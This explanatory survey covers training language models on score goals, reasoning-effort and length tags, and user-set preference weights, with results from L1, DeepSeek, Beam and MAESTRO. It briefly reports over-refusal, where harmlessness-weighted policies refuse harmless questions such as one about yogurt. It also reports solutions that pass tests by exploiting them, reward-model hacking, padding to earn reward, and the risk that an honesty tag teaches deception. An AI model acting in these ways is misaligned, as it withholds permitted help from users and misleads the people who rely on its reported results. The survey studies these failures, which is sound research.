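Suppose a judge scores two responses 9 and 8. Ordinary DPO raises the first relative to the second, even though the second is nearly as good. The new method turns the pair into two training examples. In one, the system prompt asks for a score of 9 and the first response is preferred. In the other, it asks for 8 and the preference is reversed. The underlying reward is

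R(x,y,g) = −(g − r(x,y))²

where g is the requested score and r(x,y) is the judge's. The method lies between outcome and objective conditioning, since the goals come from ratings of finished responses but the reward depends on whether a response matches the goal. At use, the operator asks for 10.

The researchers trained five models on UltraFeedback with both versions of DPO. UltraFeedback is a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses from 1 to 10. SPPO, the last model in the table, is a version of Gemma that had already been trained on UltraFeedback. The percentages are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

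| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | DPO with score goals | Length compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% | +38% |
| Qwen2-7B | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | −2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% | +28% |
| SPPO | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.0% | +65% |

Training with score goals beat ordinary DPO for every model, but the raw win rates overstate some of the gains. For SPPO, the lead was 25.8 points before controlling for response length and only 8.2 after. The Qwen result is the most convincing because Qwen's responses stayed the same length.

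Two further tests on Qwen show that neither extra training data nor the prompt alone explains the gain. Relabelling doubles the number of training pairs, but using only half of the original pairs still gave a win rate of 29.6%. Asking the ordinary DPO model for a score of 10 raised its win rate too, but only to 24.4%. The conditioned model also followed requests for lower scores. Its win rate fell to 28.7% when the requested score was 8 and to 25.6% when it was 6. Asking for the top score therefore worked here, despite the theoretical risk.

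High-scoring rejected responses were more useful than low-scoring ones. Leaving out the goals based on high-scoring rejected responses lowered Qwen's win rate to 29.4%, while leaving out those based on low-scoring ones raised it slightly to 31.8%. Ordinary DPO made high-scoring rejected responses much less likely, and score goals reduced this effect.

The main concern is that GPT-4 supplied the training scores, and the chat benchmarks normally use GPT-4 models as judges. Ordinary DPO used the same scores only to determine which of two responses was better, so the conditioned model had more information about how GPT-4 rates responses.

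Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues reduces this concern. Llama-3-8B wrote new responses, and PairRM, a small separate reward model, scored them. Score goals still raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 48.2%. On six tests with fixed answers, four of the models gained only 0.5 to 0.9 points on average over ordinary DPO, and Mistral lost 0.3 points. Those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show how much of the chat improvement was real.

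The choice of conditioning method also matters. When the researchers used several methods to train the same fine-tuned version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, SteerLM had a raw win rate of 8.2%, compared with 8.6% for ordinary DPO and 13.4% for DPO with score goals. SteerLM's responses were 28% longer than DPO's, so short responses don't explain its low win rate.

### The comparisons side by side

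The table adds Quark and the feedback-conditional policy. It leaves out models that let each user set the balance between objectives, since one overall win rate can't measure how well they do that.

| Method and year | Condition | Baseline | Judge | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark, 2022 | Rank of the reward | PPO | People | Equal on toxicity, more fluent by 28% to 18% | Small model and a narrow task |
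| Chain of Hindsight, 2023 | Comparative feedback and another response | PPO | 75 labellers | Preferred by 45% to 31% on summaries and 37% to 23% on dialogue | No correction for length |
| SteerLM, 2023 | Several rated attributes | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 and 12 volunteers | Implied human win rate of 59% | Different base model and data, and longer responses |
| SteerLM with HelpSteer ratings, 2023 | Ratings from two datasets | PPO | GPT-4 and 12 volunteers | Human win rate of 62.9% | Better feedback data than the baseline |
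| OpenChat, 2023 | Source of the conversation | Llama 2 Chat | Mainly GPT-4 | Average win rate of 77.3%, against 74.4% | Imitates the judge's own model family |
| SteerLM 2.0, 2024 | Five rated attributes | PPO and DPO | GPT-4 Turbo for chat | Ahead on one benchmark of four | That benchmark also guided model selection |
| DPO with score goals, 2024 | Requested score | DPO | GPT-4 models for chat | Length-controlled lead of 2.5 to 9.7 points | GPT-4 also supplied the training scores |
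| Feedback-conditional policy, 2025 | Written comment | GRPO | Accuracy on test questions | 38.7% on maths, against 38.4% | Not a test of open-ended responses |

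## How is a model trained to obey a tag that sets its reasoning effort or length?

Most of the methods compared above label finished responses, whereas objective conditioning rewards the model for meeting a request. Length is the clearest case, because a program can count tokens exactly and with very little computation. Controlling length is also useful in practice, because reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, and whoever runs the model pays for every token.

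### Rewarding a target length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a sentence such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each maths problem and trained a model with GRPO on the reward

r = r_task − α·|target − actual|

Here r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and α is 0.0003. They drew the target for each problem at random from between 100 and 4,000 tokens. With a target of 1,000, the rewards work out like this:

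| Response | r_task | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,100 tokens | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

A correct answer earns a higher reward than an incorrect one of exactly the right length unless it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. The length penalty is still strong, because moving 1,000 tokens closer to the target adds 0.3 to the reward, which outweighs a drop in accuracy of almost 30 percentage points.

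The starting model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. After 700 training steps, its average response length on maths tests was within about 3% of the target. That figure understates the error, because responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%. Another 500 steps cut it to 10%, although accuracy fell slightly at long targets. Length control was less precise outside maths, but the extra steps reduced the average error from 21% to 11% on general reasoning and from 41% to 24% on general knowledge.

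A version of the same model trained under the same 4,000-token limit, but without targets, was only about 1% more accurate.

The model also reasoned differently at different lengths. One problem required finding the square root of 324² + 432². The model added the squares wrongly and answered 625.6 when given 512 tokens, but got the sum right and answered 540 when given 3,600. Across many responses, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512. The trained model scored 20 to 25 points higher at 512 and 1,024 tokens than budget forcing, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it.

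An exact target wastes tokens on easy problems, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the number as a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 + α·(limit − actual), kept between 0 and 1, and an incorrect answer earns nothing. With the same α and a limit of 1,000, correct answers of 400, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens would earn 0.68, 0.50 and 0.35. Because the reward falls gradually with length, GRPO has differences in reward to learn from even when every response exceeds the limit. L1-Max performed as well as the model trained without targets.

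### Do other models keep to their budgets?

Telling a model to keep to a token budget is not enough if it never trained on budgets. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was told to think for around a given number of tokens. R1 overshot its budgets, and its responses grew only slightly as the budget rose. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME did not correlate with the budget.

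Training on budgets doesn't always work either. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, used L1's reward with the same α, but its main run drew targets from five values, from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, instead of a continuous range. Its maths and coding scores rose slightly, but the length penalty fell much more slowly than in trial runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the run ended before the model had learned to keep to its targets. The developers therefore tested it only with the 10,000-token target. They left open whether a larger α would have helped.

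*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar recipe with five maximum budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Training used L1's exact reward for about 300 steps and its maximum reward for about 100 more.

One difficulty is that the model has to keep track of its own length over thousands of tokens. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) inserts eight special tokens as the model writes, spaced at eighths of the budget, to mark how much remains. The model first learned what these tokens meant from worked solutions, then trained with GRPO on a reward that penalised overshooting 16 times as heavily as undershooting. In the paper's tests, training with the tokens beat the same training without them.

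The budgets used in training also mattered. After reinforcement learning with only a 6,000-token budget, the model kept 47.0% of its MATH-500 responses within 2,000 tokens when asked to. After further stages at 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, it did so for 86.8%, and its accuracy at that budget rose from 79.6% to 83.6%.

Besides the compliance rate, Wen and colleagues measured how much of the budget each compliant response used, because a model that always wrote 500 tokens would meet every one of these budgets without adjusting its length to any of them. Their model used more of the budget than a model trained with ThinkPrune, a rival method that trains for shorter reasoning without reminders. The ThinkPrune model often stopped early.

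### Setting a price instead of a target

A user rarely knows how many tokens a problem needs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model that takes an effort level instead. The system prompt begins with the line "Reasoning Effort: {effort} (range 1-100; higher values request more thorough reasoning)", with a number filled in. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt at each of a few effort levels, and the reward subtracts

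min{C_max, k(b)·ℓ/L}, where k(b) = k₀·exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here b is the effort level, ℓ the number of reasoning tokens and L a reference length. The coefficient k(b) sets the deduction for each token. It is highest at the lowest trained level, b_min, and falls exponentially as effort rises, at a rate set by τ. C_max caps the total deduction, so once a response is long enough to reach the cap, further tokens add no deduction.

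DeepSeek justifies the exponential with a simple model of reasoning. Let p(ℓ) be the chance of solving a problem after ℓ tokens, and suppose that each extra token helps less than the one before, so that the gain per token is about a·exp(−ℓ/s). The best length is the point where this gain equals the price, k(b)/L. Solving for ℓ gives

ℓ* = s·ln(aL/k₀) + (s/τ)·(b − b_min)

so equal steps in effort add equal numbers of tokens.

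The following example uses invented values. The chance of solving the problem is 0.8·(1 − exp(−ℓ/4000)), L is 10,000, k₀ is 0.4, and b_min and τ are both 25.

| Effort | Penalty per 10,000 tokens | Best length | Chance of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 6,400 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.147 | 10,400 | 74% |
| 75 | 0.054 | 14,400 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 18,400 | 79% |

If the penalty instead fell linearly from 0.400 to 0.020, the first step would add about 1,500 tokens and the last about 8,000. Reasoning length would change little across most of the effort range and sharply near the top.

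DeepSeek presents this as a motivation and doesn't claim that real lengths follow the formula. The effort line can change the model's whole strategy, for example, and agents take different numbers of turns. The formula also fails once a response reaches the cap.

### Why compare responses only within a level?

GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, so DeepSeek forms a separate group for each combination of prompt and effort level. L1 gets the same result by drawing one target length per problem, which all responses in the group share.

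Suppose a model writes four correct responses to one prompt, two at effort 25 and two at effort 100, with the penalties from the table above. The average reward is 0.70 at effort 25, 0.965 at effort 100 and 0.8325 overall.

| Effort | Length | Reward | Advantage within the level | Advantage with a shared average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,000 | 0.80 | +0.100 | −0.033 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 0.60 | −0.100 | −0.233 |
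| 100 | 15,000 | 0.97 | +0.005 | +0.138 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.96 | −0.005 | +0.128 |

With a shared average, the 5,000-token response gets a negative advantage, even though it is the better response at effort 25. Its reward is low only because each token is penalized more at that level.

With the plain policy gradient, the model still learns the right behaviour on average when the shared average is the baseline. Suppose that at effort 25 the policy chooses between the two responses with equal probability, and that a single parameter, the logit for the shorter response, controls the choice. Sampling the shorter response changes the parameter by half that response's advantage, and sampling the longer one changes it by minus half its advantage. With the level's own average as the baseline, either sample gives an update of +0.05. With the shared average, the update is −0.016 for the shorter response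 and +0.116 for the longer one, which also average +0.05.

This holds in general because the probabilities of all responses under each condition add up to 1. They cannot all rise at once, so subtracting the same number from every response's reward does not change the expected update. (An average that includes the response's own reward also shrinks the update slightly, by the same factor at every effort level.) A shared baseline therefore adds noise without biasing the direction of the expected update. The noise can still be a problem, since half the samples at effort 25 in the example push the policy the wrong way.

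Mixing levels in one group causes more problems with full GRPO. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a mixed group depends partly on how far apart the levels are. It also clips positive and negative advantages differently, so a baseline that flips their signs can change the average update. Using a separate group for each level avoids both problems but requires several responses per level. If sixteen responses are split evenly among four levels, each average uses only four.

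### What does more effort buy?

The table gives the results for DeepSeek's model at efforts 25 and 100. DeepSWE contains software engineering tasks, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and MathArena Apex contains exceptionally hard maths problems.

| Test | Accuracy at effort 25 | Accuracy at effort 100 | Increase in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% | About 2.5 times |
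| MathArena Apex, one of the eight | 25.3% | 65.6% | 29,100 to 86,100 |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% | About 2.5 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% | About 2.5 times |

MathArena Apex accounts for about 5 of the 9.2 points gained on the eight reasoning tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 1.3 points. Extra effort therefore helps most on problems the model often fails at low effort.

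Token use also depended on the problem. At effort 25, the model wrote an average of 4,600 tokens on the 2026 AIME and 29,100 on MathArena Apex. L1-Exact would aim for the same length on both. A penalty on tokens lets the model stop early when the expected benefit of more reasoning is smaller than the added penalty.

At efforts between 60 and 80, the model achieved most of its maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last step up to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for very little gain. The model had trained on only a few effort levels, but values between them gave intermediate lengths. DeepSeek's public service offers low, high and max settings, which correspond to efforts of 50, 75 and 100.

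The effort setting controls length more reliably than accuracy. DeepSeek also ran the two agent benchmarks with three different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Output grew with every increase in effort in all six combinations of benchmark and scaffold, but in most of them accuracy levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. The reward would lead one to expect this, because it penalizes tokens less at higher effort, and whether the extra tokens help depends on the task.

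### Combining a budget with a price

*BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a similar method for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the company Reflection. Its training used an explicit effort input and a linear length penalty, but the effort setting also fixed a budget. If the model used up the budget, the system stopped it and gave no reward for correctness, even if it was one step from a working program.

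When a judge model flagged a solution for passing its tests by exploiting them, the correctness reward fell to zero but the length penalty still applied. The solution therefore received the same reward as an honest failed attempt of the same length.

Reflection compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on DeepSWE. The trained model solved more tasks at similar output lengths and needed fewer tokens to reach the same score. Training also extended the range of effort over which more tokens improved the score. At an effort of 512 on Beam's scale, the model solved 35% of tasks when the training run was 79% complete and 41% at the end.

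These gains can't all be attributed to conditioning, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also have made the model better at programming, and Reflection introduced harder software tasks between those two checkpoints. A cleaner test would train a second model on the same tasks at one fixed effort and compare the two at equal length. L1's comparison with a model trained without length targets comes closer to this, and the two models had roughly equal accuracy. The evidence that conditioning gives control over length is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves responses.

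### Can the same method control tone or honesty?

The same algorithm can train a model to obey a formality tag. A developer could put "Formality: 70" in the system prompt and reward responses that match it. Compliance is much harder to measure for formality than for length, because a token count is exact, whereas a formality score has to come from people or a judge model. The policy can learn to exploit their biases, such as treating long words as formal.

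Comparing responses within a level would remove errors that shift every score in that level equally. If the judge scored everything under "formal" two points too low, the group average would also fall by two points, and the advantages would stay the same. The comparison would not remove the error involving long words, which favours some responses in the group over others.

Formality is also harder to put on a scale than length because it has no natural unit. A developer can check whether effort 60 produces a length between those at 50 and 75, but the meaning of a formality rating of 60 depends on how the judge interprets the scale. Developers would need to test the formality setting against human ratings that weren't used in training.

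Honesty is even harder to train with a tag, because the judge would have to determine what is true and, for some definitions of honesty, what the model itself represents as true. Otherwise, it would reward convincing falsehoods. The tag would also need low settings, and training on those would teach the model to deceive on request. Low effort settings are useful because short correct answers take less compute, but most developers would want honesty to be a fixed objective that no tag can reduce.

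A user who raises the effort setting wants more careful work, but the length term in the reward only counts tokens. In maths and programming, the reward for correct answers largely corrects for this, because useless extra tokens don't improve the score. Essays and advice usually have no such check, so a model trained to write more under "thorough" could earn its reward by padding.

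## Can one model serve different preferences through its prompt?

A single model can learn to follow preference weights written in its prompt, and in some tests it has matched separate models trained for each set of weights. However, reward models did nearly all the judging in those tests, and nobody has shown that this training works better than describing the preferences to a strong current model in ordinary words. Training a model towards one viewpoint can also make it worse at adopting others on request.

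### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

An effort setting is already a kind of preference weight, because it sets the price of a token against the value of a correct answer. The same idea extends to qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If each quality i has its own reward r_i, and the user gives it a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, the combined reward is

r_w(x,y) = Σ w_i·r_i(x,y)

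Here are three invented responses to one prompt, scored under two opposite sets of weights.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Response A scores higher when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6, and B scores higher when that weight is lower and harmlessness counts for more. At 0.6, both score 0.66.

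A response is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of all such responses, or the set of policies whose average scores are Pareto-optimal in the same sense. All three responses above are on the front because switching from any one to another improves one objective and worsens the other.

Yet no weighting selects C. It comes closest when the weight on helpfulness is 0.6, where it scores 0.64 and the others score 0.66. On a graph with one objective on each axis, C lies in a dent between A and B, and a linear weighting can select only points where the front bulges outwards, which the literature calls supported points. A user who wanted at least 0.55 on both objectives would need C, but could not get it by adjusting the weights.

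This limit can disappear when a policy is judged by its average scores. A policy that wrote A half the time and B half the time would average 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.60 for harmlessness, which beats C. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) explains that weights can reach the whole front if policies can mix this way. But a user who asks once gets either A or B, neither of which is balanced.

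Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced behaviour either. In the example, every helpfulness weight below 0.6 selects B. A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual, because the policy then keeps some probability on each response.

### From many models to one

The direct approach is to run RLHF once for each set of weights. It optimises every trade-off separately, but a developer who wants eleven settings has to train and store eleven models.

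Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters according to how much weight the user gives each objective. Two objectives therefore need only two training runs, whatever trade-off the user wants. However, neither run optimises for a mix of the two, so the quality of a mix depends on how well the averaged parameters work.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, reduced this to one model by extending outcome conditioning to several scores. Their method has three stages:

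1. Reward models score every response in a dataset on each objective. The model learns to imitate the responses with the scores written into the prompt.
2. The model writes new responses to prompts that request high scores. The algorithm discards those that fall below a threshold on every objective and trains on the rest, together with the better original examples.
3. At use, a formula turns the user's weights into target scores for the prompt.

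The third stage is necessary because a weight of 0.5 on each of two objectives expresses equal concern for both, whereas a score halfway up each scale describes a mediocre response. Yang and colleagues therefore request the maximum score for any objective with at least an equal share of the weight. Below that share, the requested score falls in proportion to the weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the prompt requests the maximum score on the first objective and a score 40% of the way up the range on the second. This worked better than mapping each weight directly onto its score range.

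With equal weights, the formula sets the target scores for both objectives to their maximum, a combination that few responses in the data come near. The second stage adds examples with unusually good combinations of scores, so the model has to extrapolate less.

In tests with Llama 2 7B on dialogue and summarisation, Yang and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context gave better trade-offs between rewards than Rewarded Soups or separate models trained for five weightings. In the dialogue experiment, the separate models took 1,477 GPU hours and Rewarded Soups took 623. Rewards-in-Context took 54 with its first stage alone and 153 with two rounds of training on new responses. The same reward models scored both the training data and the results, so the trained model may have learned their quirks.

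Conditional Language Policy, also from 2024, applies the preference weights to the network's parameters instead of putting them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues keep several replicas of some parameters and combine them according to the user's preferences. At inference, the method resembles Rewarded Soups, but it samples different preference weights during training, so it optimises the combinations as well as the extremes. Lee and colleagues also found that models conditioned through the prompt were particularly sensitive to which preference weights they saw in training.

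### Choosing which weights to train on

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, addresses this sensitivity. It puts a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt, along with a description of each objective, and trains the model with PPO on the weighted reward. It is therefore a form of objective conditioning.

Developers usually draw the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of weights that add up to 1. For two objectives, setting both of its parameters to 5 makes most draws close to an even split, 1 makes every split equally likely, and 0.5 favours the extremes. Lee and colleagues found that, of these three settings, 5 worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness, where the model barely changed its behaviour.

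Training on an average over weights can also neglect the hard ones. Suppose 90% of the weights drawn are easy to serve and 10% are hard. One policy scores 0.9 on the easy weights and 0.3 on the hard ones, and another scores 0.8 and 0.4. Training would favor the first because its average is higher, 0.84 against 0.76, even though it does worse on the hard weights.

MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution as training proceeds:

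1. It draws eight prompts with weights from the current distribution, and the policy responds.
2. It shifts the distribution towards the weights under which those responses scored worst.
3. It draws 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and updates the policy on the responses.

For the second step, MAESTRO compares each reward with the others in the batch so that a reward with a wide numerical range doesn't dominate. It also keeps the distribution spread out instead of jumping to the single worst set of weights. However, a low score doesn't show how much the model could improve, so the method could devote training to a trade-off that is hard for any model and gain little.

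Starting from Llama 2 7B, Lee and colleagues compared the methods on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups whose experts train on mixtures of objectives. Panacea puts the weights into small adapter layers and draws them from a fixed distribution. The scores below are weighted rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness, measured at eleven settings.

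| Method | Average score | Score at the worst setting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.976 | 0.293 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 1.124 | 0.407 | At least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.828 | 0.024 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 0.766 | 0.315 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1.320 | 0.760 | 9.0 |

The improvement was larger at the worst setting than on average, as expected from a method that targets the hard weights. The variation between five runs was small compared with these gaps.

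Training a separate model for each of the eleven settings took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's shared model matched or exceeded their results. In theory, a dedicated model can do at least as well in its own setting as a shared model with the same architecture, so where the shared model scored higher, the dedicated runs must have missed the best reward they could have reached. The result shows that sharing a model did little harm to performance here, but not that sharing is inherently better.

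In one BeaverTails prompt, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

The advantage was much smaller on summarisation, where MAESTRO came third on average score and Bone Soups scored highest at the worst setting. The two objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the original post. Their reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figure was 26%. Because the summary scores were almost unrelated, the weights had little conflict to control. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every setting.

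The adaptive weights also helped more with some objectives than others. For harmlessness and helpfulness on a second dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, the best fixed distribution covered the same range as MAESTRO with slightly worse trade-offs. For humour and helpfulness, none of the three fixed distributions covered MAESTRO's range. However, the humour score came from a classifier that favoured brief, casual replies, so part of the conflict with helpfulness may have been about length.

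To check for reward hacking, Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell well behind the methods trained with reinforcement learning. The lead that Yang and colleagues had reported for Rewards-in-Context may therefore have depended partly on which reward models they used for scoring. Lee and colleagues' comparison included no human ratings, and the responses were at most 128 tokens long.

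### When a model ignores its weights

A model can train with weights in its prompt and still learn nothing from them. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) found this in *Vector Policy Optimization* when they used a conditioned version of GRPO as a baseline.

One method trains a model to produce a varied pool of answers for a search program to choose from, rather than to let users set preferences. The model writes several answers in one response. The method then draws several sets of random weights, finds the best answer under each set, and rewards the response with the average of those answers' scores. A duplicate answer doesn't raise this reward, so the model benefits from covering different trade-offs.

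The baseline used a simpler way to get variety. It gave the model a set of reward weights and used them to reward one answer. The task was to plan a route through a maze, with rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava, but no route could satisfy all four. The table shows the best score among three and among six answers, with the four rewards weighted equally. The starting model and ordinary GRPO have no entry for six because the paper reports their scores for other numbers of answers.

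| Method, with Qwen3-4B | Best of three | Best of six |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.341 | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.432 | – |
| GRPO conditioned on equal weights | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| GRPO conditioned on random weights | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.512 | 0.576 |

The conditioned model did no better with three extra answers or with different weights in its prompt. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues concluded that it had collapsed onto one kind of answer and begun to ignore the weights.

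GRPO may make this collapse hard to escape, because it learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward.

But the conditioned model also scored well below the model it started from, which suggests that the training run failed more generally. A policy that ignored the preference weights could still have learned a good compromise, as ordinary GRPO did. The result shows that conditioning can fail, but it comes from one small model on one task, so we can't tell from it how often that happens.

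Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they reproduced MO-ODPO, an earlier method that writes weights into the prompt and trains with DPO. The trained model's responses hardly varied with the weights, even after four passes through the data. The original experiments, which trained all the parameters of a larger model, did produce a range of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that success depends largely on how steerable the starting model is. If it never writes responses that differ on the relevant objectives, changing the weights can't change which response is preferred.

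Incomplete conditioning also changes the effect of the KL penalty. If a policy's outputs didn't depend on the reward weights in its prompt, training would optimise for the average weights, so each of two rewards would count for about half. With the same β, the penalty would then be twice as strong relative to each reward as when training on that reward alone. Lowering β to compensate for this improved MAESTRO's trade-offs, but those runs also raised a separate limit on how far the policy could move.

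### Why the reward has to depend on the context

Each of MAESTRO's reward models scores one quality of a response without using the weights, and the formula then combines the scores. This works only if developers can express the preference as weights on scores they already have. A request such as "explain this to a ten-year-old" changes what counts as a good explanation, so the reward model needs the request as input.

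If the reward does not depend on the context, then in the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, the context affects the reference policy but not the term exp(r(x,y)/β). Training therefore changes the odds between two responses by the same factor in every context.

Suppose a reward model scores a technical explanation of vaccines 0.8 and a simple one 0.6, regardless of the reader. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the technical version by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the original model gave a ten-year-old the simple version 80% of the time, the trained model would do so only 35% of the time. Training on a reward that leaves out the context would therefore remove much of the model's existing ability to adapt to its reader.

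In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built data to test whether reward models use context. They paired the same two responses with different contexts that reverse which response is better. A model that ignores the context can get only half of these comparisons right, however well it judges general quality. They found that existing models benefited from the added context but did not fully use it. A reward model they fine-tuned to use context did better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tested.

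Reward models can also fail to account properly for the context in the prompt. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues found that policies with most of their weight on harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the separate model used for checking penalised them. The conditioning worked in that the policy followed its weights, but the training reward was based on the wrong meaning of "harmless".

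### Would an ordinary prompt do as well?

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a prompt alone was not enough to make one model serve different preferences. They gave the same weighted prompts to the model from which MAESTRO's training began, and its responses barely changed. They then asked a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness, and a policy trained on humour and helpfulness to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. These transferred policies covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's.

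Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns a general ability to act on stated preferences. But the test is limited because helpfulness was in both pairs. A policy that learned to be less helpful when told to might become briefer and more casual as a result, which the humour classifier would reward.

The starting model also doesn't represent today's models well. It was a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023, and current models follow instructions far better. In Castillo and colleagues' tests of requested concepts, plain prompting of Qwen2.5-3B did about as well as a model pretrained with conditions. A fair test of preference weights would compare a strong current model before and after conditioned training, with people as judges.

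Such a test should also try different wordings. An untrained model has no basis for treating "Be 80% harmless" differently from "Be 70% harmless", but it might follow "answer fully, but mention any legal risks" much better. Even MAESTRO depended on wording as well as numbers, since removing the descriptions of the objectives narrowed the range of its responses. Training is most clearly useful when users need a fine-grained numerical scale, because the reward can define what each number means.

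### How one-sided training weakens steering

Prompting works only if the model can still adopt the requested perspective after post-training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether models keep this ability by training them to favour one side of a disagreement over values.

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that covers six dimensions of cultural values. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. For uncertainty avoidance, the choice might be between planning a trip's itinerary in advance and leaving it open. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve runs per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.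 They excluded all questions about work and family from training.

They measured three things during training:

- The default is the option that the model chooses when the prompt mentions no perspective.
- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to answer from either perspective. The model has to succeed for both.
- Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can identify the option that fits a described perspective, again for both.

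Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' default early in the first pass through the data, until they chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Steerability fell gradually as training continued. When steering failed, the models gave the trained answer whichever perspective the prompt requested. DPO and RLHF had both effects too, and steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

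The models kept some flexibility for longer in free-form answers. Some could still write arguments for the opposing view after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. This ability also declined with more training.

Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to separate two explanations for failed steering. They call it a "can't" failure when the model cannot identify which answer fits the requested perspective, and a "won't" failure when it can identify that answer but does not give it. Recognition often fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test. On a smaller set, it recognised the right answer but did not give it.

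They then tried to repair the final Llama 3.1 models, which scored close to zero on both recognition and steerability, by fine-tuning them only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt a perspective. After a small number of updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. A model can therefore have a strong default and still be easy to steer.

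The models recovered quickly, so they probably had not lost their understanding of the opposing view. A model that ignored the description and always picked its trained answer would also score zero for recognition, because it would always be wrong for one of the two perspectives. The training may have taught the models to do this on any question with two such options, which would also explain why flexibility lasted longer in free-form answers. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the recovery may partly reflect transfer between similar tasks.

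Another weakness of the multiple-choice measure is that its scores describe a preference between two replies that the model would often not have written. The measure compares the probabilities of the two answer letters, but after RLHF those letters together had less than 40% of the total probability in most of the models.

The experiment was also deliberately extreme. Each model trained repeatedly on a few hundred questions that all pushed it in the same direction. Developers of released models combine many objectives and include varied instructions. The results therefore identify a risk of one-sided training, but they do not measure how much steerability released models have lost.

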